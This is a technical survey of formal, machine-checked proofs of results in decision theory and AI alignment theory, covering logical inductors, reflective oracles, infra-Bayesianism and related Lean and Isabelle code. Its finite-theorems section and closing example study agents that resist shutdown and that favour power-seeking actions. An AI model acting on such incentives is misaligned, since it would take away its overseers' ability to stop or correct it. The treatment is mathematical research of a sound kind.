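The definition builds on `PrefRel`, which contains the axioms above, so an AI that is "aligned" in this sense is indifferent between all lotteries, including catastrophic ones. Correcting the continuity axiom would fix this but leave two other problems.

The deference principle is backwards. Suppose people like q more than p. Whenever p is at least as good as some option, q is too, so the condition in parentheses holds. The principle then requires the AI to rank p at least as high as q, the opposite of what people want. The last `pref p q` should be `pref q p`.

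The safety constraint requires that for every lottery p with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery q at least as good as p. Every preference relation satisfies this constraint, even that of an agent that likes catastrophes best, because p is at least as good as itself and so q can be p.

The code on learning rewards from human feedback assumes, as the axiom `reward_learning_vnm_compliant`, that any reward model that fits a non-empty, consistent dataset of comparisons has complete and transitive preferences. For a model that compares expected utilities, this follows directly from the ordering of the real numbers, whatever the data. But in Li's definition that comparison is only a default, which a user can replace with any relation.

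The axiom then leads to a contradiction, so anyone who uses it can prove False. A counterexample is a relation that ranks lottery p above lottery q and makes no other comparisons, together with a dataset that contains only the pair (p, q). The model fits the data, so by the axiom its preferences are complete. But the relation is incomplete because it doesn't rank p as at least as good as itself. An axiom audit would flag every theorem that depends on this axiom.

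The remaining code contains no theorem about alignment to grade. A lemma that "safe" exploration policies have complete and transitive preferences only restates an assumption from their definition. The function that should construct a utility function is a placeholder that gives every outcome utility 0. In the worked example about shares, the agent answers "yes" to every comparison, and a comment lists utilities, such as 0.85 for Apple, that this code can't have produced. Li's text mentions a verified bound on regret and a theorem that connects learned rewards to alignment, but the printed code contains neither.

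### Kolmogorov complexity in HOL4

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes an agent's probabilities as given. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent that learns to act in any computable environment, gets its probabilities from a *universal prior*, which favors simple explanations. The measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas no program much shorter than the string itself can print a typical sequence of a million coin flips.

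Catt and Norrish mechanized Kolmogorov complexity in HOL4 in 2021. Catt (2022) includes the work as a chapter of *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* and gives theorems about AIXI as the work's eventual goal. The HOL4 definition gives the complexity of a string x on a machine U, which takes a binary string as its program. If no program outputs x, the complexity is `NONE`, which represents infinity. Otherwise, it is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The machines come from an existing HOL4 library in which programs are terms of the λ-calculus, so the development doesn't have to assume anything about which functions are computable.

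The *invariance theorem* justifies speaking of "the" complexity of a string. A universal machine U can run the programs of any other machine V after reading a fixed description of V. The complexity of a string x on U is therefore at most its complexity on V plus a constant that doesn't depend on x.

Catt and Norrish also proved that no program computes Kolmogorov complexity. If one did, another program could search for the first string with complexity at least m. The search program and m together would describe this string in about log m bits plus a constant. For large m that is fewer than m bits, which contradicts the string's complexity being at least m.

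The third group of results concerns *prefix-free* sets of strings, in which no string is the beginning of another, so a machine can detect where each string ends without a separator. Strings can be made prefix-free by writing as many 1s as the string has digits, then a 0, then the string, so that 101 becomes 1110101. By the *Kraft inequality*, the sum of 2^(−length) over any prefix-free set is at most 1. For the set {0, 10, 11}, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A related inequality of Kolmogorov and Kraft bounds the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all strings x, where K(x) is the complexity of x on a machine with prefix-free programs, so one can treat 2^(−K(x)) as something close to a probability.

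All these results are at grade 1. An alternative in Coq, *A synthetic undecidability proof of Kolmogorov complexity* (Lauermann, 2021), appeared in the same year as the HOL4 version. It assumes as an axiom that every total function from numbers to numbers in Coq is computable, as Bailitis did for Löb's theorem, so it is grade 2. An older Isabelle proof, in *Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random* (2008), covers the Kraft–Chaitin theorem, a converse of Kraft's inequality. Given any computable list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can compute a prefix-free set of strings with those lengths.

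### The distance to Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, *Solomonoff induction*, starts from a universal machine running a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips. The universal prior gives a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. A program of length n contributes 2^(−n), so shorter programs count more. The method predicts the next bit after x by comparing the probabilities of x0 and x1.

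The mechanized results stop before this definition. Several steps remain:

- **A new kind of machine.** Catt and Norrish's machines stop and return a finite string, but prediction needs machines that can keep adding to their output.
- **The universal prior.** Some programs output x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of x0 and x1 can add up to less than that of x. The prior is therefore only a *semimeasure*, and ordinary probability libraries don't apply to it directly. Catt names this as an area for future work.
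- **Convergence.** Solomonoff's main theorem states that the predictions approach the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data.
- **The agent.** AIXI chooses actions as well as predicting, so its definition also needs environments that respond to actions, rewards, and a proof that a best policy exists.

The universal prior and AIXI are uncomputable, but they can still be defined in HOL4 or Lean, which support reasoning about functions that no program computes, such as Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff's convergence theorem and the optimality theorems for AIXI appear to be at grade 4. So do the other results about agents in Catt's thesis, including a proof that any agent that explores enough to become optimal in every environment will eventually be incapacitated.

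### Markov decision processes

The theory of acting in a known environment is much further along. In a *Markov decision process*, an agent chooses an action in each state, and that state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and the cost or reward. Most reinforcement learning theory starts from this model.

*Securing the Foundations of an Intermediate Language for Probabilistic Program Verification* (Bøving and Matheja, 2026) traces the mechanized theory to Johannes Hölzl's work in Isabelle, which Schäffeler and Abdulaziz extended with equations for expected costs. Bøving and Matheja built a Lean version on top of Mathlib and use it to verify programs that make random choices. They first construct a probability distribution over infinite sequences of states. This requires the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which had recently been added to Mathlib.

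They then prove that the optimal expected total cost is the *least* solution of an equation. In this equation, the cost from a state is the immediate cost plus the expected cost from the next state, under the best choice of action. "Least" is necessary because the equation can have other solutions. For example, if a state costs nothing and always leads back to itself, the equation for its cost v is v = 0 + v, which every number satisfies even though the true cost is 0.

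These results are at grade 1. Reservoir's small package *Basic Probability Formalization in Lean* addresses two further facts that reinforcement learning relies on. An agent can act optimally with a *stationary* policy, which always chooses the same way in the same state, and dynamic programming can compute such a policy.

One could describe AIXI's environment as a Markov decision process by taking the entire history as the state. The transition probabilities would then have to come from the universal prior, the part nobody has mechanized. The agent would also remain outside its environment, so this description wouldn't help with the problem reflective oracles address.

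### Agreeing to disagree

Robert Aumann's agreement theorem is about two agents who have the same prior probabilities and then learn different things. If their current probabilities for an event A are *common knowledge* (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), the two probabilities are equal.

The proof is short. An agent's information divides the possible worlds into cells, and the agent knows only which cell contains the actual world. Let E be the set of worlds consistent with what is common knowledge. E is a union of the first agent's cells, and in each of them that agent gives A the same probability a. The probability of A given E is therefore a. By the same argument for the second agent, it is b, so a = b.

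Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains Lean proofs of Aumann's agreement theorem and of a variant for *p-belief*, in which agents need only believe things with probability at least p, rather than know them. The proofs accompany the 2026 paper *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally*, by Chen, Eltschig, Kominers, Ono and Zhang. The company's AI system, AxiomProver, proved both theorems, and the authors then cleaned up the proof of the original theorem by hand. Both theorems are at grade 1.

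In a comment under *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what anyone learned from the Lean proof of Aumann's theorem, since people have known for half a century that it requires a common prior. The objection is reasonable for Aumann's theorem, because the usual statement already includes that assumption. The debate theorem had received much less scrutiny, and its Lean version differs from the paper's on an assumption that decides whether the protocol works.

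## What the unmechanized theorems would need

As of early December 2026, no published development in any major proof assistant appears to contain the existence theorem for logical inductors, the one for reflective oracles, or any part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that can't represent their environment exactly. These results are all at grade 4, but what their machine-checked proofs still need ranges from a few definitions to a whole theory of efficient computation.

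### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat the daily prices of mathematical sentences as an agent's beliefs. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so a price between 0 and 1 acts as a probability. The agent has to buy and sell at its own prices. The condition that no efficient trader can exploit them rests on these definitions:

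- **Deductive process.** A program lists theorems, for example those of PA, and Dₙ is the finite set it has listed by day n.
- **Trader.** A trader is a program that takes n and writes an order for day n. The number of shares is a formula in the prices so far, such as "buy 1 − 2p shares of φ, where p is today's price of φ".
- **Plausible world.** A world assigns true or false to every sentence and respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if every sentence in Dₙ is true in it.

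A plausible world can still contradict arithmetic. Some plausible world makes both "the 173,498th digit of π is even" and "the 173,498th digit of π is odd" true until Dₙ rules out that combination. This notion is weak, but it lets a program check plausibility with a truth table.

A trader *exploits* the market if the total value of its trades, over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above. The trader then risks a limited loss for a potentially unlimited gain. A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

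For example, suppose PA neither proves nor refutes φ, and the price of φ falls towards 0. A trader can buy one share when the price drops below 1/2, another when it drops below 1/4, and so on. Together the shares cost less than 1. Since PA never refutes φ, on every day some plausible world makes φ true, and in that world the trader's holdings are worth more with each purchase. So a logical inductor's price for φ can't approach 0.

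### A Lean skeleton of the criterion

In Lean the criterion might look like this:

```lean
abbrev Market := ℕ → Sentence → ℚ     -- price of each sentence on each day

inductive Amount                      -- number of shares, as a formula in prices
  | const (q : ℚ)
  | price (day : ℕ) (φ : Sentence)
  | add (a b : Amount)
  | mul (a b : Amount)
  | max (a b : Amount)
  | safeInv (a : Amount)              -- 1 / max(1, a)

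abbrev Trader := ℕ → List (Sentence × Amount)

def value (P : Market) (T : Trader) (n : ℕ) (W : World) : ℚ :=
  ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1),
    ((T i).map fun (φ, a) ↦ a.eval P * (W.payoff φ - P i φ)).sum

def Exploits (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) (P : Market) (T : Trader) : Prop :=
  let values := {v | ∃ n W, W.Plausible (D n) ∧ v = value P T n W}
  BddBelow values ∧ ¬ BddAbove values

def LogicalInductor (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) (P : Market) : Prop :=
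  ∀ T : Trader, NoForesight T → PolyTime T → ¬ Exploits D P T

theorem exists_logicalInductor (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence)
    (hD : ComputableProcess D) :
    ∃ P : Market, ComputableMarket P ∧ LogicalInductor D P := sorry
```

For each purchase, `value` multiplies the number of shares by the payout per share in W minus the purchase price per share, then adds up the results. A negative number of shares represents a sale. `NoForesight` requires that an order for day n refer to no price from a later day. `ComputableMarket` requires that a program compute the prices and that they lie between 0 and 1.

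Most of the names the skeleton leaves undefined are easy to define. `Sentence` could come from Saitou and Noguchi's library, with `World` treating quantified sentences as atoms. `PolyTime` is harder and easy to get wrong. Mathlib's definitions compare running time with the length of the input, and the number n has only about log n binary digits. A trader that reads n in binary would have time polynomial in log n, whereas the paper allows time polynomial in n. The Lean version has to supply n in unary, as a string of n symbols, or the theorem will cover far fewer traders.

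The order of the quantifiers matters too. The theorem above allows a different market program for each D, even one with knowledge of D built in. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one algorithm that works for every deductive process, so a faithful statement would put the algorithm first and make D its input.

### Why a logical inductor exists

The algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into one trader, the *trading firm*, and each day sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

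The market maker wants prices such that the firm buys only at price 1 and sells only at price 0. If the firm orders 1 − 2p shares of φ at price p, it orders nothing at price 1/2. If it always buys one share, the price 1 is safe, because a share never pays more than that. To find such prices for any firm, the market maker can use the map that takes a list of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the firm would order, and replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. By *Brouwer's fixed point theorem*, a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point unchanged. At such a point, a sentence that the firm wants to buy must have price 1, and one that it wants to sell must have price 0.

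Continuity is essential because a trader that buys one share when p is below 1/2 and otherwise sells one could profit at any price. Below 1/2 it profits if φ is true, and at 1/2 or above it profits if φ is false. All the operations in `Amount` are continuous, which rules out such traders.

Brouwer's theorem gives no way to compute the fixed point, whose coordinates may be irrational. The market maker therefore goes through all lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ in any world. Some rational list close enough to the fixed point has this property, so the search ends. A Lean proof can use the ordinary, non-constructive theorem to show that the search halts, without needing an algorithm for approximating fixed points.

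The firm gives each trader a budget to keep one trader's losses from cancelling another's gains. Suppose a trader has a budget of 10, and in some plausible world it has already lost 8 and could lose 4 more on today's order. Only 2 of the budget remains in that world, so the firm halves the order. The scaling factor is 1/max(1, 4/2), which is why `Amount` includes `safeInv`.

The firm includes a copy of the kth trader with every budget b = 1, 2, 3, …, scaled by 2^(−k−b). All the copies together can lose at most 2. If trader k exploits the market and never risks losing more than b, its copy with budget b trades without interference, so the firm's gains have no upper bound. But the market maker limits those gains to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and this contradiction proves the theorem.

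### Brouwer's theorem in the libraries

Brouwer's theorem is no longer much of an obstacle. Isabelle's *Brouwer Fixpoint* is a translation of John Harrison's HOL Light proof and is part of Isabelle's analysis library. Lean's *Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, an entry in a benchmark of hard theorems for AI systems to prove, lists further proofs in Coq and in Lean outside Mathlib. According to the notes in Lean's *Schauder fixed-point theorem*, written in spring 2026, Mathlib had part of Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result from which Brouwer's theorem follows, and a proof of Brouwer's theorem was still waiting for review.

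*Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* uses another combinatorial method. It proves Scarf's theorem by a parity argument about "rooms" and "doors", applies the theorem to finite grids on a simplex, and obtains the fixed point as the grids become finer. It then extends the result to products of simplices. A cube is a product of intervals, which are one-dimensional simplices, so this version applies directly to the market maker.

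### How much complexity theory it takes

The existence proof uses little complexity theory. The firm needs a list of all polynomial-time traders, which it can get by pairing every program with every polynomial. The polynomial sets a time limit, and a program that hasn't finished by then is stopped and places no order. The proof has to show that simulating the traders on this list is computable, but not that it is fast. Some time limit is necessary because no program can list exactly those traders that produce an order every day.

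The theorems about what logical inductors learn require much more. One of them is that if a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … in polynomial time, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs take far longer to find. To prove this, one assumes that the price is often below, say, 0.9, and builds a trader that buys at those times. The trader must keep its possible losses bounded, so it has to find out which earlier purchases have paid off by simulating the deductive process for as long as its time limit allows. For each of these theorems about inductors, someone has to prove that a particular trader runs in polynomial time.

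Showing that an algorithm runs in polynomial time takes a sentence on paper, but a proof assistant needs a library of facts about polynomial-time functions, such as that composing two of them gives another, or that a loop with polynomially many short steps still runs in polynomial time. Mathlib has the definitions for such a library but has long had few theorems about them. The Coq and Isabelle proofs of the Cook–Levin theorem, the starting point of the theory of NP-completeness, include many running-time arguments of this kind.

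By November 2026, Lean's leaderboard credited the AI system Axiom Prover with proving that a machine can multiply two n-digit integers in time proportional to n log n, which shows that Lean's definitions can support a difficult result. The statement uses Mathlib's `TM2ComputableInTime`, which refers to an actual machine with several stacks and fixes how it reads pairs of numbers. But a bound for one function doesn't provide the general rules that proofs about traders would use repeatedly. The benchmark isn't meant to provide them either, since Lean's description requires only that proofs be correct, not that they be readable or reusable.

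Some of the theorems in *Logical Induction* also concern the market's beliefs about its own prices. They need a theory that can represent the market's program, so mechanizing them would require results on arithmetization such as those in Saitou and Noguchi's library.

### Reflective oracles

Each question to a *reflective oracle* consists of a rational number p and a randomized program M that may itself consult the oracle. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle may answer at random, so O(M, p) stands for the probability that it answers "yes". It is reflective if, for every M and p:

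- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1
- if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, then O(M, p) = 0

Here M runs with access to the same oracle O. If neither condition applies, the oracle may answer with any probability.

Let M be a program that queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than 1/2, q would have to be 1, but then 1 − q would be 0. If 1 − q were less than 1/2, q would have to be 0, but then 1 − q would be 1. So q is 1/2, and neither condition applies.

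The proof that such an oracle exists for all programs at once starts with an arbitrary oracle O. For each question (M, p), the two conditions allow the answer to be only 1, only 0, or any value from 0 to 1. These allowed answers define a *set-valued* map F from oracles to sets of oracles, and a reflective oracle is an oracle O that lies in F(O).

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a set-valued map F from a non-empty compact convex set K to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point x that lies in F(x), if each F(x) is non-empty and convex and the graph of F is closed. Lean's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem* sketches a proof from Brouwer's theorem. The proof averages values of F to build a continuous function whose graph is close to that of F, applies Brouwer's theorem to get a fixed point of that function, and takes a limit as the approximation improves.

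When Lean's benchmark organizers wrote that page, Mathlib had no proof of Kakutani's theorem. By 1 June 2026, Lean's leaderboard showed that ByteDance's Seed Prover had proved it in Lean, along with Brouwer's theorem, Schauder's extension of Brouwer's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, and Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium. The Lean proof of Kakutani's theorem is perhaps not in a form suitable for a library. The benchmark's version also requires F to satisfy the continuity condition on all of ℝᵈ, not just on K. If K is a cube, this is easy to arrange by moving each outside point to the nearest point of the cube before applying F.

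A remaining difficulty is that Kakutani's theorem covers finitely many dimensions, while an oracle has one coordinate for each of infinitely many questions. The usual proof relies on an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem, but a limit argument avoids it:

1. List the questions. For each N, fix the answers to all questions after the Nth at 0 and apply Kakutani's theorem to the first N. This gives an oracle O_N that meets the two conditions for those N questions.
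2. Choose a subsequence along which every answer O_N(M, p) converges. The limit is an oracle O.
3. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability greater than p when it uses O. Then some number of steps is already enough for this probability to exceed p. In that many steps M can ask only finitely many questions, so its probability also exceeds p with O_N for large N in the subsequence. Hence O_N(M, p) = 1 for all such N, and O(M, p) = 1.

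The argument for output 0 is the same. Mathlib has the compactness theorems for step 2, but nobody appears to have used a proof assistant to define the programs, which can flip coins, query an oracle and run forever. Defining them doesn't require much measure theory, because the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps is a finite sum of products of oracle answers, and the probability that it ever outputs 1 is the limit as t grows. A program with a step limit is a finite random computation with an oracle, much like those in the Lean proof of the debate theorem.

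Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, who introduced reflective oracles in 2015, applied them to games. Each player asks the oracle whether one action has a higher expected payoff than another and acts on the answer. The oracle may answer at random if the actions are equally good. The players' behaviour is then a Nash equilibrium. Once the oracle's existence has been proved in Lean, this result should be fairly easy to mechanize, because several Lean projects already define finite games. Reservoir lists one that derives Nash's theorem from Brouwer's.

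### Credal sets and infradistributions

Solomonoff induction and similar methods assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. An agent smaller than its environment can't count on this. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory as a theory of reinforcement learning for this *non-realizable* case. For instance, an agent might know that the even-numbered bits it sees are all 0 but know nothing about the odd-numbered ones.

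The simplest tool is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. The agent values each option by its lowest expected payoff over the set. If the chance of rain is anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.2, and one that pays 1 if it stays dry is worth 0.5. Together the tickets always pay 1, but their separate values add up to 0.7.

*Infradistributions* generalize credal sets. Each one is a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure whose total mass need not be 1 and b is a non-negative number. The value of a payoff function f is the minimum of m(f) + b over these pairs, where m(f) is the integral of f with respect to m.

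Updating on an observation shows why the extra number is useful. Suppose an agent considers two distributions, μ₁ and μ₂, and all mixtures of them. It then observes an event E that has probability 0.9 under μ₁ and 0.1 under μ₂. Let f₁ and f₂ be the expected payoffs of some plan given E under μ₁ and μ₂, each between 0 and 1.

If the agent would have received 0 had E not happened, the plan was worth the smaller of 0.9f₁ and 0.1f₂ before the observation. Unless f₁ is very low, that is 0.1f₂, so the agent should concentrate on doing well under μ₂. If the agent would have received 1, the plan was worth the smaller of 0.9f₁ + 0.1 and 0.1f₂ + 0.9, and μ₁ determines the value for almost every plan. The right update therefore depends on what the agent would have received if E had not happened. Conditioning each distribution separately loses both the probability of E and the payoff outside E. A pair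 (m, b) keeps the probability in the mass of m and the payoff in b. Kosoy and Appel then rescale the result so that payoffs of 0 and 1 keep the values 0 and 1.

### The duality theorem

One can describe an infradistribution either as a set of pairs or as the function h that gives each payoff function its value. The main structural theorem of the theory states that the two descriptions are equivalent. On a compact metric space X, the functions h that arise this way are exactly those with the following properties:

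- If f ≤ g everywhere, then h(f) ≤ h(g).
- A mixture of two payoff functions is worth at least the same mixture of their values.
- A small change in f changes h(f) by at most a constant times as much.
- h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

Checking that a suitable set of pairs yields such an h is easy. For the converse, fix a continuous function f. By the second and third properties and the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is a linear function ℓ such that h(g) ≤ h(f) + ℓ(g − f) for every g. The first property implies that ℓ(u) ≥ 0 whenever u ≥ 0, so by the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, ℓ is integration with respect to some measure m. Let b = h(f) − m(f). Then m(g) + b ≥ h(g) for every g, with equality when g = f. So h is the minimum over all pairs (m, b) found this way.

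Mathlib has both theorems that this argument cites, Riesz–Markov–Kakutani and Hahn–Banach. Someone mechanizing the theory would still have to define infradistributions and use Hahn–Banach again to prove that different sets give different functions. This holds for sets that are closed and convex and that contain every pair (m, b′) with b′ > b whenever they contain (m, b). Someone could also define infradistributions as functions h from the start and use the sets only where a proof needs them. The updating rule, for example, is a short formula in h.

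### What Mathlib's probability library contributes

Mathlib already has most of what a theory of learning agents requires if the theory uses a single probability distribution. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes about 10,000 lines of Lean on Markov kernels. A Markov kernel gives a probability distribution on one space for each point of another. In Degenne's example, the probability of good weather is 0.8 after good weather and 0.4 after bad weather. Kernels can also describe how an environment responds to an agent's actions.

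The central result is the *disintegration theorem*, which splits a joint distribution of two quantities into the distribution of the first and a kernel that gives the distribution of the second for each value of the first. The theorem assumes that the second quantity takes values in a *standard Borel* space, as most spaces in applied mathematics are. Mathlib uses the theorem to define conditional distributions and the *posterior kernel*, which turns a prior and an observation into updated beliefs. Degenne notes that the developments of kernels in Isabelle and Rocq don't discuss disintegration.

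The proof is harder for a family of joint distributions, because the conditional distributions must also vary measurably across the family. Degenne approximates the first space by finer and finer finite partitions, where a conditional probability is a ratio, and uses a martingale convergence theorem to pass to the limit.

An infra-Bayesian version replaces each distribution in a kernel with an infradistribution. Suppose that the chance of good weather tomorrow is between 0.7 and 0.9 after a good day and between 0.3 and 0.5 after a bad one. Today is good, and a ticket pays 1 if the weather is good in two days. Tomorrow the ticket will be worth 0.7 if the weather is good and 0.3 if it is bad, so today it is worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. In terms of h, combining two such kernels means applying one function inside another, and the main thing to prove is that the result varies continuously.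 Degenne's formula for combining Markov kernels has the same nested form, with integrals in place of minima, but his disintegration theorem doesn't carry over. Kosoy and Appel have their own version, which applies in fewer cases.

### Infinite histories

A learning agent acts for an unlimited time, so its theory needs a probability distribution over infinite histories. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem constructs one from a sequence of kernels, which give the distribution of the next state after any finite history. Bøving and Matheja used this theorem for Markov decision processes. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) describes the Lean proof, which needs no assumptions on the spaces.

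Much of the work went into converting between differently grouped products. On paper, mathematicians treat (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) as the same space, but in Lean they are different types, and a kernel defined on one can't be applied to a point of the other. Marion avoided most of the conversions by having every kernel take the whole history up to time a and return the whole history up to time b, with the part up to a unchanged. Kernels of this form can be composed directly. Hölzl's earlier Isabelle version avoids the problem because it uses the same space at every step, but it constructs only a measure, whereas Marion's gives a distribution over infinite histories for each possible beginning.

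Marion's proof relies on the probabilities of disjoint events adding up. Worst-case values don't add up this way, as the rain tickets showed, so infra-Bayesian histories need a different argument, which is fairly simple for credal sets on compact spaces. Nested minima give the value of any payoff that depends on finitely many steps. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which is in Mathlib, such payoffs come arbitrarily close to every continuous payoff on infinite histories. If two payoffs differ by at most ε, their worst-case values also differ by at most ε, so the values extend to all continuous payoffs. General infradistributions need more care, because the constant in the third property can grow with each step.

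Other extensions of probability theory in Lean are less relevant here. *Formalizing Quasi-Borel Spaces in Lean 4* (Vandikas and Sotoudeh) presents over 8,000 lines of Lean on quasi-Borel spaces, which handle random functions better than measure theory does. Measure theory has no suitable notion of a measurable set of functions in general. An agent's policy is a function from histories to actions, but when there are finitely many actions and observations, the policies form a compact metric space, and ordinary measure theory is enough.

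One part of infra-Bayesianism has nothing to mechanize yet. Kosoy has proposed a logic whose statements describe infra-Bayesian beliefs, so that a hypothesis's complexity could be measured by the length of its description. *infra bayesian logic* tries several ways to give these statements a precise meaning, but none of them works. Some of the maps involved are not continuous.

### Finite theorems

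Several well-known alignment theorems concern finite sets of actions, states or outcomes. As of December 2026, none of the four below appears to have a published machine-checked proof, although the libraries already contain most of what their proofs need.

**Quantilizers.** An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated utility may pick one whose estimate is badly wrong. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which instead chooses at random from the top fraction q of actions, ranked by estimated utility and weighted by a trusted base distribution γ. If γ is uniform over 100 actions and q is 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten actions with the highest estimates. Taylor proved that for any non-negative cost, even one the designers don't know, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of choosing from γ directly.

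The reason is that a quantilizer's probability of choosing action a, written Q(a), is never more than γ(a)/q. The rest takes a few lines in Lean:

```lean
theorem cost_bound {A : Type*} [Fintype A] (γ Q c : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
    (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) (hQ : ∀ a, Q a ≤ γ a / q) :
    ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ (∑ a, γ a * c a) / q := by
  rw [Finset.sum_div]
  refine Finset.sum_le_sum fun a _ ↦ ?_
  calc Q a * c a ≤ γ a / q * c a := mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_right (hQ a) (hc a)
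    _ = γ a * c a / q := by ring
```

Completing the theorem requires defining Q and proving `hQ` for it. If the cutoff falls in the middle of an action's probability, the definition should have the agent choose that action with only part of its weight.

**Shutdown.** Designers might want an agent to have no preference about when people shut it down. Elliott Thornley has proved several theorems on why this is difficult, with a simple argument at their core. Suppose an agent can shut down early (X), shut down late (Y), or shut down equally late after doing better work (Y⁺). It prefers Y⁺ to Y, but has no preference between X and either of them. If its preferences are complete, X is exactly as good as both Y and Y⁺. By transitivity, Y is then as good as Y⁺, which contradicts the agent's preference for Y⁺. Thornley responds by giving up completeness. The argument uses only the axioms for a preference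 relation, which Parsert and Kaliszyk have already stated in Isabelle.

**Power-seeking.** Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in many Markov decision processes, most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open. For example, suppose going left leads to state A, going right allows a choice among B, C and D, and only the final state's reward counts. If left is strictly better under some reward function, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so right is optimal in at least half of all rearrangements of any four given rewards. If the four rewards are all different, right is optimal in exactly three quarters.

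The general theorem compares how often each policy visits each state, and the part about agents that hardly discount the future involves a limit. Bøving and Matheja have defined Markov decision processes in Lean, and a package on Reservoir about optimal policies is another possible starting point. Mathlib has the theory of permutations. The missing part is a precise definition of when one set of options contains a copy of another.

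**World models.** Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that one can recover an approximate model of the environment from the choices of any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals. Suppose an action leads from one state to another with probability 0.3, but we don't know this number. We can estimate it by offering the agent two goals: that this transition happens at most k times in 100 tries, or more than k times. A perfect agent chooses the likelier goal, so as k increases, it switches from the second goal to the first at k = 30. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat earlier or later, but the error in the estimated probability shrinks as the number of tries grows.

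A mechanized proof would need bounds on how far the number of successes is likely to be from its average. The goals also set no deadline for the 100 tries, so even with finitely many states the theorem is about infinite histories, which Marion's theorem supplies. The Lean statement would also make clear that "contains a world model" here means that a certain procedure computes the transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

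None of these proofs involves a provability predicate or a model of computation. Most of the effort would go into stating the definitions correctly. The table orders this section's results by how much is missing, from least to most.

| Result | Already available | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown argument | axioms for preferences | a statement |
| Quantilizer cost bound | finite sums | the definition of a quantilizer |
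| Power-seeking | Markov decision processes, permutations | copies of option sets, a limit for patient agents |
| World models from behaviour | infinite histories, basic probability bounds | goals about histories, the recovery procedure |
| Duality for infradistributions | Hahn–Banach, Riesz–Markov–Kakutani | the definition of infradistributions |
| Infra-Bayesian agents | the duality argument on paper, Stone–Weierstrass | infradistribution-valued kernels, updating, infinite histories |
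| Existence of reflective oracles | Kakutani's theorem outside Mathlib, compactness | randomized programs with oracles |
| Existence of logical inductors | Brouwer's theorem, basic computability | traders, budgets, a clocked list of polynomial-time programs |
| What logical inductors learn | definitions of running time | the existence theorem, a usable theory of polynomial-time functions |

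## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

Many of the missing items in that table are definitions. If one of them is wrong, a complete proof that uses it may establish a different theorem from the one intended.

### A shutdown theorem about no agents

Suppose we want to prove that every agent in a certain class obeys a shutdown request. In a very simple model, an agent is a function `act`. Its input is `true` if a request has arrived and `false` if not, and its output is one of two actions, working or switching off. The class should contain agents that do their work and also react to requests:

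```lean
inductive Action | work | off

structure Cooperative (act : Bool → Action) : Prop where
  diligent   : ∀ r, act r = Action.work    -- it does its work
  responsive : act true ≠ act false        -- it reacts to a request

theorem obeys (act : Bool → Action) (h : Cooperative act) :
    act true = Action.off :=
  absurd ((h.diligent true).trans (h.diligent false).symm) h.responsive
```

The proof is valid and uses no axioms, but the class is empty. The condition `diligent` should apply only when no request has arrived. As written, it covers both values of `r`, so the agent must keep working even after a request. An agent that always works never reacts to anything, so no agent satisfies both conditions. The proof derives a contradiction from `h`, from which anything follows. The opposite conclusion, that every agent in the class ignores the request, has an even shorter proof, `h.diligent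 true`.

A *sanity-check lemma* is a small theorem that tests a definition. The obvious one here is that the class has a member, `∃ act, Cooperative act`. Anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck, and will find that the negation is provable instead:

```lean
theorem no_such_agent : ¬ ∃ act, Cooperative act :=
  fun ⟨_, h⟩ ↦
    h.responsive ((h.diligent true).trans (h.diligent false).symm)
```

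Replacing the first condition with `act false = Action.work` repairs the definition. The agent that switches off exactly when asked then satisfies it. The theorem also gets a real proof. There are only two actions, so an agent that works when there is no request and does something different when there is one must switch off when asked.

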